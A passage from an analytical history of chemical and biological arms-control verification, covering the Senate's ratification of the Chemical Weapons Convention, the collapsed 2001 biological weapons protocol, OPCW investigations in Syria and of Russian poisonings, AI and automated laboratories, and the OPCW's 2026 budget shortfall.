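The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. Officials normally need a warrant to search private property for evidence of a crime, and a judge must find probable cause to suspect wrongdoing before issuing one. Opponents said the treaty would force the government to allow searches without a warrant or probable cause.

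Challenge inspections raised the hardest problem. A government that requests one has to state its suspicion, but Bailey argued that it does not have to give enough evidence to satisfy an American judge. It also does not have to name the exact site until 12 hours before the inspectors land. Forbes concluded that the United States would have to violate its Constitution or refuse inspections, and that other countries would copy a refusal. He also cited the former judge Robert Bork, who had warned that taking samples might amount to seizing private property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

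Biden answered that the treaty lets a country take its constitutional rules on searches into account when it grants access. For routine inspections, the government could use an administrative warrant. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that a judge may issue such a warrant without evidence against a particular company, if officials chose the company under reasonable standards. Biden offered to require a criminal warrant based on probable cause for challenge inspections of private firms that refused entry.

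Bailey objected that Iran might then write similar protections into its own constitution. Biden complained that opponents first attacked the treaty for ignoring Americans' rights and then attacked the remedy for weakening inspections. "They're both true," Bailey replied. She had a point, since a rule that lets an innocent American company refuse a search may also help a guilty company elsewhere. The problem did not arise at US government facilities, which could not claim a private owner's right to refuse.

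### The cost of staying outside

The treaty would ban trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members from April 2000, which gave exporters a strong reason to support ratification. American negotiators had insisted on penalties for countries that stayed out, and those penalties would fall on American companies if the Senate rejected the treaty.

The CMA said in 1996 that restrictions on trade with non-members could cost its industry as much as $600 million a year in exports. A White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, repeated the figure as sales at risk. Under questioning from Helms, Webber corrected it, saying that the estimate, now $500 million to $600 million, covered imports as well as exports of Schedule 2 chemicals.

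According to the RPC paper, the CMA's March 1997 breakdown put at most $227 million of exports and $426 million of imports at risk. The exports were about 0.38 per cent of all US chemical exports. Critics added that American companies could make many of the imported chemicals themselves, and that these sales might eventually make up for the lost exports.

Helms then claimed that more than half of the $227 million came from amiton, a Schedule 2 pesticide sold mostly to countries that had not ratified the treaty. Webber could not confirm this and promised an analysis, which was not available when the committee printed its record. If Helms was right, the CMA had misjudged the effect of the ban on those sales. American companies could keep selling to non-members if the United States stayed out, but would have to stop after April 2000 if it joined and the buyers did not.

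Webber said the larger danger was that other countries would extend their restrictions beyond Schedule 2. Germany had already announced new limits on trade with non-members from 29 April, and he feared barriers like these could affect much of the industry's $60 billion in exports. Helms doubted that European governments would put up barriers against their own companies' American plants. Webber said a little under 30 per cent of the CMA's members had foreign owners.

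The documented losses were small for an industry of this size, and the CMA had supported a ban since 1978, long before these penalties existed. But the penalties help explain why it lobbied so hard in 1997. The exporters that would lose sales already had a powerful trade association, while many of the companies that would face the paperwork did not yet know about the treaty. The threat of lost sales was also credible because Germany, Britain and Japan were already committed to joining.

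Helms suspected that the industry also had another commercial motive, which was to weaken export controls. Carpenter had once told the committee that an effective treaty might loosen them, and the CMA had joined a coalition supporting a bill to reduce them. Webber said the association did not want to remove any controls on precursors, though he hoped a single international system might eventually replace the separate national ones.

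### The vote and the conditions

The senators debated national security as well as business. Chuck Hagel, a Republican on the committee, said he would base his decision on national security and that everything else mattered less. The administration and leading senators spent months negotiating conditions that might win over doubters. On 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

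The resolution that reached the floor had 33 conditions. The White House and senators had agreed on 28 of these, and the Senate removed the other five in separate votes. Several of the 28, in the text published by the U.S. Senate (1997) and in Bowman's summary, answered objections from the hearings:

- If a company refuses entry, the government must get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection.
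- No sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- If an OPCW employee deliberately leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a financial loss, the OPCW must waive that person's immunity or settle the matter to the company's satisfaction. Otherwise, the United States must withhold half of its yearly contribution.
- The president must certify every year that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not significantly harming American chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms.
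- The president must also certify every year that the Australia Group's export controls remain effective.

Another condition was meant to make enforcement stricter. If the president finds persuasive evidence that a member is violating the treaty in a way that threatens US security, the president must urgently seek a challenge inspection.

### The implementing law of 1998

American companies still had no duties under the treaty until Congress passed a law to create them. The Senate approved a bill in May 1997, but the House attached it to a measure on missile sales to Iran, which Clinton vetoed for reasons unrelated to chemical weapons. The chemical weapons bill became law in October 1998 as part of a large spending act. By then, the United States had belonged to the treaty for nearly 18 months without a law requiring its companies to file declarations.

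The law made it a crime to develop, make or possess chemical weapons, set up the reporting system and protected companies' confidential information. Bowman describes several provisions that worried the treaty's own supporters:

- The president may refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives no government this right.
- Samples may not leave the country for analysis, as the Senate had already required.
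- The law exempts some unlisted organic chemicals, including incidental by-products and waste streams, from reporting and inspection. Congress meant this mainly to help paper manufacturers, but critics thought the wording was too broad.
- Companies can seek compensation from the US government if OPCW employees cause them to lose trade secrets. Critics feared that weak claims would succeed.

Supporters had hoped to change the bill when the House and Senate met to settle their differences, but they couldn't because the House added it to the spending act without amendment.

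### The effects on the treaty and on companies

The power to refuse inspections was the most serious concession. A challenge inspection is useful because the accused government cannot refuse it. The United States could violate the treaty by using this power, and critics warned that even if no president ever used it, the law would encourage other countries to claim the same right. The damage is hard to measure because no government has requested a challenge inspection. The law may have made governments less willing to rely on the procedure, but the political risks of accusing another country also explain why it has not been used.

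The rule on samples has probably made little difference to routine inspections, because inspectors seldom take samples and normally analyse them on site. The rule would matter more if another government accused the United States of making chemical weapons. An American laboratory would then have to do any off-site analysis, and the accuser might not trust the result.

The warrant requirement also matters mainly for challenge inspections. The OPCW chooses sites for routine visits by set rules, which fits the Supreme Court's standard for an administrative warrant. A challenge inspection might instead need a criminal warrant, which requires evidence against the particular site, so a judge could stop inspectors from entering a private company even when the US government wanted to let them in.

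Some of the opponents' predictions about cost were much too high. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Rebarber (1994) expected the OPCW to cost at least $500 million a year and perhaps several times as much. Its budget for 2026 was €82.9 million. Rebarber also thought the OPCW might need to carry out as many as 1,000 inspections a year, including those at weapons sites. It now carries out about 200 a year at industrial sites worldwide, so few American plants can have received frequent visits.

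There is less evidence about what American companies paid to comply. On 31 December 1997, Clinton gave the required assurance that the treaty was not significantly harming American firms (Clinton 1997, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting a Certification Required by the Ratification Resolution*). This assurance covered only the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals and came before companies had any legal duty to file declarations, so it did not show whether the fears of firms like Dixie were justified.

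There appears to be no publicly documented case of an OPCW inspector stealing an American company's secrets. This is somewhat reassuring, because the Senate's conditions require the president to tell Congress about any deliberate leak that causes a financial loss. But a company might not know it had lost a secret, or might prefer not to say so. Challenge inspections, which Bailey considered the greatest espionage risk, have never taken place, so nobody knows whether the protections against spying would work in one.

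## The biological weapons protocol that failed in 2001

While the Senate was arguing over the chemical treaty, diplomats in Geneva were trying to add a similar inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975. That treaty also bans a whole class of weapons and defines them by purpose. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful uses. A drug company may grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine but not a weapon.

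The treaty has no inspectorate and requires no declarations. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, wrote that this had reduced the treaty to a gentleman's agreement. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, part of which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992.

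That admission persuaded governments to try for something stronger, as did the discovery of an Iraqi programme and the completion of the chemical treaty. In 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would bind only the countries that ratified it. About 55 countries took part in the talks, which ran from January 1995 to the summer of 2001.

### What the draft would have required

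In March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a 218-page compromise text that borrowed heavily from the chemical treaty. Governments would send a new international organisation yearly declarations covering biodefence laboratories, high-containment laboratories, sites that worked with listed germs and toxins, and certain production plants.

The organisation's staff would make "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random. No country would receive more than seven a year, and each visit would involve up to four people for up to two days. If discussions did not resolve a question about a declaration, the staff could make a clarification visit. Governments could also request an investigation of a suspected violation, either at a facility or at the scene of an unusual disease outbreak.

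Western governments disagreed about how closely the protocol should follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, describes the split in *The BWC Protocol*. The European Union wanted broad declarations and random inspections. A second camp, with strong support in Washington, thought the chemical treaty was a false analogy and wanted few declarations and a small organisation.

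### Why biology was harder to inspect

The chemical treaty relies on quantities. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, so thresholds in tonnes cover many of the plants that could supply a weapons programme. A few kilograms of a biological agent could be enough for an attack, and because organisms multiply, a government would not need to keep a stockpile. Inspectors could not calculate a mass balance as they do for thiodiglycol, because the amount of a living organism on a site changes as it grows.

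Russia nevertheless proposed threshold quantities for germs and toxins, and wanted any facility holding less than the threshold to be presumed compliant with the treaty. Most governments objected that fixed definitions and amounts would create loopholes. Ward suspected that Russia wanted to protect a continuing weapons programme. When the Russian delegation asked for definitions of terms such as "biological weapon", a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant.

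Inspectors can learn little from a plant's equipment, because a weapons programme would grow an agent in the same kinds of fermenter that companies use to make vaccines, antibiotics, vitamins, beer and yogurt. Sometimes even the product is the same, as in Tucker's example of a vaccine against a toxin, which a manufacturer makes by producing a large amount of the toxin and neutralising it late in the process. Chemical inspectors can look for Schedule 1 chemicals, which an ordinary factory has almost no legitimate reason to hold, but a vaccine plant may have a good reason to keep a dangerous germ.

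Biological samples also posed a greater commercial risk than chemical ones. A competitor who obtains a sample of ink may learn its formula but still has to work out how to make it. A living sample can reproduce, so anyone who took one could obtain the organism behind a company's product. A 1999 US law stated that a single bacterial strain can represent a large share of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

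### What the drug companies would accept

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main American drug trade association, offered expert help with the protocol but did not present itself as a driving force behind it. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) sets out PhRMA's position. The article was a joint effort by members of PhRMA and of the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured a stronger protocol.

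PhRMA accepted yearly declarations and challenge investigations, provided that companies could use managed access to protect their secrets. It rejected all visits that were not prompted by an accusation, because it thought their value did not justify the risk to confidential information and to a facility's reputation. The federation considered these visits essential.

The CMA had taken nearly the opposite position on chemical plants. It accepted routine inspections and in 1991 asked for wider ones that would also cover competitors.

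The two industries also took very different positions on challenge inspections. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. PhRMA wanted an investigation to go ahead only if three-quarters voted in favour. On a council of 41 members, like the OPCW's, 11 governments could have blocked an investigation by withholding their votes. Since PhRMA also opposed routine visits, its terms would have left most declared plants with little chance of ever being inspected.

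PhRMA and the federation did agree on several protections for American companies. They wanted site managers, not government officials, to decide what inspectors could see at private facilities. Owners would help prepare declarations about their plants and would have to approve them. Companies could also comment on proposed inspectors. The federation hoped these concessions would win more industry support for the protocol.

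The drug companies objected to the biological protocol, but not to arms control in general. PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, which had more than 650 member companies and affiliates, both supported ratifying the chemical treaty in 1997, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The chemical treaty burdened them less than the biological protocol would have, because the protocol would have put drug and biotechnology plants among its main subjects. The same fact sheet quotes the CMA as saying that most of the chemical treaty's new requirements would fall on chemical manufacturers.

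Drug companies also had less of a role in designing the rules. *The CWC and the BWC Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2000), an editorial in the journal of the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, described their dialogue with governments as often superficial and sometimes polarised. The US government was partly responsible, because for three years its agencies could not agree on a negotiating position. The defence, energy and commerce departments wanted lighter inspections, as PhRMA did, while the National Security Council staff wanted stronger ones. In September 1997 PhRMA's representatives went to the council's staff and insisted that the government adopt a position. It did so in January 1998, during a confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections.

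### Export controls and biodefence

Business secrets were only one of the obstacles. In 2000, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, named compliance monitoring and export licensing as the main ones.

Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to limit national export controls. They wanted governments to approve a sale of biological equipment whenever the buyer's government promised peaceful use. Under their proposals, a panel of experts would have been able to overrule a refusal, and members would have had to abolish export-control groups such as the Australia Group. Western governments feared that they would have to sell to a suspected weapons programme or reveal the intelligence behind their suspicions. Similar complaints about export controls had troubled the chemical talks, but these proposals went further, and Iran said there would be no protocol unless negotiators settled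 the trade dispute.

Developing countries also wanted the protocol to promote their biotechnology. Under one of their proposals, the new organisation would have cut its random visits in any year when it received too many requests for technical help. Ward argues that this would have put development ahead of arms control. The American government had also called development secondary to security during the talks. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) replied in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that many countries saw development and security as complementary, and that technical help gave them a reason to join.

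The United States was particularly concerned about biodefence, which includes research on vaccines, detectors and protective equipment. It had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and feared that full declarations would expose sensitive work. It also argued that narrower declarations would let a violator hide. Pearson and colleagues point out that the Americans had persuaded other governments to cut the number of biodefence and production sites covered, and then criticised the declarations as incomplete.

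### The American rejection and the defenders' reply

On 23 and 24 July 2001, more than 50 of the negotiating countries supported Tóth's text as the basis for final decisions. The next day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not accept it, even with changes.

In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley said that chemical precursors are made in a limited number of recognisable plants, which governments could list and inspectors could visit regularly. By contrast, he said, the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant biological facilities, and these kept changing. The protocol would cover an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would also be in countries unlikely to be making weapons. Mahley concluded that the visits would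 put trade and defence secrets at risk with almost no chance of finding a violation.

Pearson and colleagues answered that the draft concentrated on the most relevant sites rather than trying to list every site that might be relevant. Surveys suggested that the most relevant sites were few. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries about 50 between them. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide. The organisation would visit about 3.6 per cent of them a year, so an average site would receive a random visit about once every 28 years. By comparison, the OPCW planned to inspect 8 per cent of Schedule 3 sites in 2000.

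They also thought Mahley had exaggerated how thorough the chemical system was, since its thresholds leave many plants undeclared. The burden on drug companies would be small compared with existing regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration made about 22,000 inspections a year, while the protocol allowed at most seven random visits to the whole country.

Governments had also tested visits of this kind, and between 1996 and 2000 they reported 11 practice visits at sites including vaccine factories, drug plants and biodefence laboratories, in countries including Switzerland and Iran. Pearson and colleagues say these visits showed that the risk to secrets was minimal. In September 2000 Mahley himself had told Congress that chemical inspections had not sacrificed sensitive information, and that he was confident of protecting it equally well in biology.

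The defenders were more convincing than their critics on cost and confidentiality, although volunteers had hosted the practice visits, and companies with the most valuable secrets may not have been among them. The defenders were less convincing on detection, because a small team making a rare visit to a declared site would have struggled to prove a violation, and a government could do its secret work elsewhere. Pearson and colleagues replied that a violator using a declared site could never be sure of escaping notice, and that governments should compare the protocol with the existing treaty, which gave them no visits.

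Some participants wanted to adopt the protocol without US participation. Tóth decided against it because the United States had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation. The talks collapsed that summer, as Whitehair and Brugger reported for the Arms Control Association.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, later brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from drug and biotechnology companies to plan trial inspections. Chemical companies had hosted their trials while negotiators were still writing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Dando and Whitby (2025) describe two decades of stalemate over the Biological Weapons Convention, which eased only when the United States raised the question of strengthening the treaty at a conference in 2022. As of August 2026, the treaty still had no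 standing international verification system.

### Why the two efforts ended differently

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain such outcomes by two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If these look alike, inspectors need closer access. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If they use it widely, inspectors with close access are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the treaty.

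Vaynman and Volpe place modern biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control because light inspections would miss violations and thorough ones would reveal too much. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley applies their argument to AI and notes that the building around a fermenter may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

Military and civilian uses of chemistry are also hard to tell apart, and civilian industry uses chemistry at least as widely as biology. Vaynman and Volpe place chemistry outside the dead zone because chemical weapons had a narrow role in armed forces, so inspections threatened few other military secrets. They attribute the treaty's protections for trade secrets to chemistry's wide civilian use. That wide use therefore did not prevent an agreement by itself.

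The difference in distinguishability explains more. Chemical inspectors can account for large quantities and check for listed substances that should not be present, while biological inspectors would have had fewer such signs to look for. Closer inspection was not an easy remedy, partly because of integration. It could have exposed a company's best strain or a government's biodefence work.

These features made an agreement difficult, but they do not explain why the protocol failed in 2001. In July 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in endorsing declarations, visits and investigations, and the Clinton administration later accepted random visits to declared sites. By July 2001 George W. Bush had replaced Clinton as president, while biology had not become much harder to inspect.

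*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the American rejection of the protocol to concerns about proprietary information. Those concerns were real, but the drug companies' opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because the Clinton administration had accepted random visits despite PhRMA's objections. The companies might have had more influence later, because the protocol would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the chemical treaty had passed with only seven votes to spare even with the chemical industry's support.

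Ward believes the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because every country had to agree. In May 2001 a group including China, Pakistan and Iran had asked to set Tóth's compromise aside and return to the older draft. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds, a power that Congress had given the US president over chemical inspections in 1998. Before the final session, an Arms Control Association article had argued that negotiators were running out of patience and that the text already met Washington's most important demands.

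Both accounts may be right, since a text that satisfied America's allies could still have been unacceptable to Russia or Iran. The United States withdrew first, so those governments never had to decide whether to block it.

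## What industry inspections did not reveal: Syria and Russia

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force for almost 30 years. Caves and Carus (2022), in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*, report no known case of a State Party using chemical weapons during the first 15 of those years. After that, Syria's former government used them repeatedly, and several governments have accused Russia of using them too. There is no public sign that a routine inspection of a chemical plant gave warning of any of these attacks.

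### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria had not joined the treaty when rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes. To avert them, and under Russian and American pressure, President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to join the treaty and hand over its stockpile, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). Syria became a State Party that October.

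Syria told the OPCW that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, writes that the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by the following year, and that Assad kept using chemical weapons to try to stay in power.

Establishing who was responsible for an attack often took years. In January 2026 the OPCW published its findings on an incident at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, more than nine years earlier. Its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter controlled by a Syrian air force unit had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder, which struck a cave system and injured 35 people. This was the seventh incident for which they had tried to identify the perpetrators. Syria's new government had given them access to its territory and original documents.

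OPCW staff doubted Syria's declaration from early on. Since 2014 they have identified 26 issues with it, of which only seven had been resolved by March 2026. The other 19 involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared or that inspectors could not verify. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025) describes "11 years of obstruction by the former regime". The organisation therefore knew that the declaration had gaps long before it could search for the missing weapons.

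### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's Director-General took a nine-point plan to Damascus, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025), and inspections of suspected sites began in March 2025. The OPCW believes more than 100 locations beyond the declared ones may have been part of the weapons programme. By June 2026 inspectors had visited over 20, many of which had been inaccessible under Assad, as Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reported.

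The inspectors used familiar methods, and the main change was that the government now let them in. They took samples, interviewed experts from the old programme and collected documents, including 34 boxes that the new authorities handed over in January 2026. One sample contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another site showed signs of nerve agents.

Even so, evidence could disappear. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave them in place, but inspectors could not visit until the area was safe. When the inspectors arrived in late January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that somebody had removed them on 24 December and they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors saw what may have been pieces of them. The government opened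 an investigation.

The largest discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, quotes the OPCW's head as saying this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in the country since 2014. In early November, an OPCW team identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

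States Parties suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW in 2021, and the Executive Council restored them on 9 July 2026. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), another state news agency report, says the decision was made by consensus. The decision recognised a change of government and did not mean that the search was over. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he did not expect Syria's declaration ever to be completely accurate. Israeli air strikes had complicated the search, and the OPCW had to evacuate its team in March 2026 because of the regional war.

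### Poisonings linked to Russia

Russia declared the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed it all. Less than six months later, a Novichok attack in Salisbury poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July 2018 after contact with the same agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

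If Britain is right, Russia had either left some of the agent out of its declaration or made more. In either case, inspectors could not learn from watching Russia destroy its declared stockpile whether it held a small quantity elsewhere.

Alexei Navalny survived his poisoning with a related nerve agent in 2020 and died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been poisoned a second time. They had identified epibatidine, a lethal toxin first found in a South American frog, in samples from his remains.

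Epibatidine is on none of the Schedules. The OPCW's Director-General replied to the five governments that this did not affect its legal status, because any toxic chemical used to kill people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The general purpose criterion outlawed the poison, as it had the unlisted nerve agent of 2020, but gave inspectors no advance notice of either.

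### Chemicals used in Ukraine

Ukraine has asked the OPCW for technical help since Russia's full-scale invasion. OPCW teams have made three visits, and their reports confirm that several battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that armies may not use as a method of warfare.

The OPCW has not said who used the tear gas. In March 2026 the Director-General noted that allegations against both sides were still increasing. In a policy brief, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, treats the results of the visits as confirmation that Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops. Laboratory results can show which chemical was present but cannot by themselves identify the army that released it, so FDD's conclusion has to rest partly on other evidence.

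The United States had already accused Russia in May 2024 and imposed sanctions, according to FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The accusation covered chloropicrin as well as tear gas. Chloropicrin was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used as a pesticide, which puts it in Schedule 3. If the accusation is correct, this is the case closest to ordinary industry, because companies make the chemical openly and lawfully.

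In July 2025, Russia asked for its own OPCW visit. Russia and the OPCW were still discussing the legal and technical details in March 2026.

### Separating the failures

Plant inspections had little chance of exposing Syria's programme. Syria did not join the Convention until October 2013, so OPCW inspectors had no right to enter its factories before then. The weapons discovered in 2026 were finished munitions, and a mass balance at a civilian factory cannot reveal bombs that an army has already filled and hidden. Inspectors might have found something if a declared company had supplied the army with listed precursors after 2013. But the evidence published so far mostly concerns military sites and the state's own stores.

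Industry inspections could not have detected the Russian cases either, for different reasons. A poisoning requires far less of an agent than any industrial threshold, and Novichoks were not on a Schedule until 2020. Tear gas and chloropicrin are produced lawfully, so an inspector at a factory would see normal production. The violation occurs when soldiers use the product, and producers' declarations do not cover that use.

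Intelligence partly failed. Western governments had long kept quiet about Novichoks. In Syria, outsiders suspected the government of hiding weapons but either did not know or did not publicly say where most of them were.

The next problem was enforcement. OPCW staff could record their doubts about Syria's declaration, but they could not make the government answer truthfully or open its military bases. Any member state could have requested a challenge inspection of any site, but none did. They did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, and that was a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival.

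Politics limited what the OPCW could do even after an attack. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In June 2018, States Parties voted to let the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators there. That mandate covers only Syria, so States Parties would have to decide separately to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical weapons use in Ukraine, for example. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023 but remains a State Party with a vote in the Conference.

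Salisbury and Ghouta are therefore not evidence that inspectors at an ink factory do their work badly. But the design as a whole is still open to criticism, because it relied on challenge inspections for the remaining sites, and governments did not request them even when they had strong suspicions.

### The destruction of declared weapons

The OPCW's most measurable success is the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that States Parties had declared by 2023. Inspectors counted the weapons, monitored their destruction and checked what was left. In October 2025, they made their last visit to the final American destruction plant, at Blue Grass in Kentucky, to verify the disposal of leftover components.

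Some older weapons remain. Japan abandoned chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, or about 86 per cent. The OPCW still inspects old munitions in countries such as Belgium and France, as well as former weapons factories that now do civilian work. In the months before March 2026 it visited one such factory in Russia and another in Iraq.

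This record shows that governments will let international inspectors into highly sensitive military sites when they have decided to give up a weapon. It is weaker evidence that inspectors can find weapons a government wants to keep. Syria destroyed the weapons it had declared but kept or rebuilt an undeclared capability, and Russia did the same if the accusations against it are correct.

Destroying the declared stockpiles still mattered, because a hidden reserve of 42 bombs, though dangerous, is a smaller threat than tens of thousands of tonnes of agent ready for use in a war between major powers. Destroying them also made it harder for a government to justify new production as a response to a rival's arsenal.

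### Whether inspections deter

The OPCW has carried out almost 5,000 routine industry inspections, and none is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. Declared plants may contain no weapons programmes, either because inspections deter them or because nobody wanted to put one there. Inspectors may also have missed something, or governments may have settled a problem quietly. The Director-General's summary of the 200 inspections in 2025 gives the number of visits by type of site but not the inspectors' findings.

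The British figures give a rough idea of the risk that a violator would run by using a declared plant. An average British site making unlisted chemicals receives a visit about once in 19 years. If each year's selection were independent, the chance of at least one visit during a five-year weapons project would be:

1 − (18/19)⁵ ≈ 24 per cent

For an average Schedule 2 site, with one visit in about ten years, the chance of a visit within five years would be 41 per cent. Inspectors would also have to recognise the violation. If they had an even chance of doing so on each visit, the chances of discovery over five years would fall to about 12 and 23 per cent. The real odds could be higher for a plant that looks suspicious, because the OPCW takes risk into account, or lower in a country with many more sites.

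A risk of that size could easily deter a company, whose managers would risk prison for a small part of its revenue. It would probably matter less to a government that controls the prosecutors and can use a military site. Inspections may still be worthwhile if they push a government to use such a site, because it then has to build and staff a secret plant instead of borrowing a commercial one.

The Syrian and Russian programmes fit this account but do not prove it. The Soviet Union developed Novichoks at state institutes before the treaty existed, so a preference for secret military sites cannot be due to OPCW inspections alone. Iraq's programme in the 1980s is a better comparison, because prosecutors suspected European companies of supplying it. No State Party is known to have openly built a programme on commercial suppliers in that way since 1997. But national export controls also became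 much tighter over the same period, and their effect is hard to separate from the treaty's.

Armies may also have lost interest in chemical weapons for reasons unrelated to verification. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (September 2026), John Erath describes a general view that these weapons have little military utility and pose too high a risk to civilians. Governments that share this view would have given them up with or without inspections. The best-supported conclusion is that inspections make it riskier to misuse declared plants, but it is unknown how many governments have changed their plans as a result.

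### Smaller plants, online sales and automated laboratories

The treaty's tonnage thresholds are based on the assumptions that producing weapons on a significant scale requires a substantial factory and that a factory is easier to find than a laboratory. As chemical equipment becomes more compact and adaptable, more of the plants that could be misused may fall below them.

Online trade also weakens the assumption that a supplier knows its customers. A chemical company that sells to a few long-standing industrial buyers can notice an odd order more easily than one that sells to strangers through a website. The OPCW's customer-checking guidelines of late 2026 address this problem. Sellers are well placed to help because they see an order before the chemical ships, whereas a declaration reaches The Hague months later and may not mention the buyer. The checks still depend on sellers being careful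 and on national authorities following up reports.

In December 2024 the OPCW set up a group of experts to examine artificial intelligence. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that AI tools were speeding up legitimate chemical research and could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. The group paid particular attention to automated laboratories, some of which customers can operate remotely. Most are still in advanced research centres, but commercial versions are becoming cheaper and easier to run.

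A weapons programme has traditionally needed experienced chemists in the same place as their equipment, and inspectors and intelligence agencies can look for both. The experts warned that automation and remote access in these laboratories could make those signs less reliable. They recommended that the OPCW monitor the field, work with the companies and universities developing it, and run exercises based on realistic cases. They also saw value in developing indicators of possible misuse and sharing them with governments.

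The same report recommends using AI to improve verification. The OPCW receives large numbers of declarations, and software could extract the figures, make old submissions searchable and flag inconsistencies for staff to check. This could help with the long-standing problem of mismatched import and export records. It would not reveal an undeclared plant, although the group also suggested using AI to analyse satellite images and other public information when preparing for missions.

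### The funding crisis of 2026

By late 2026 the OPCW was short of money for its existing work. On 23 November its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a quarter of the €83 million annual budget (about €21 million) was missing, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The main cause was that the United States, the largest contributor, had not paid its full share for the year. By mid-October it had paid only about 20 per cent, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (Prime, 2026), a Russian news agency report citing *The Washington Post*.

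Koblentz wrote in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, just as Syria's new government was making progress. The State Department has said that the work of the affected agencies directly advances American national security (Stricker 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*).

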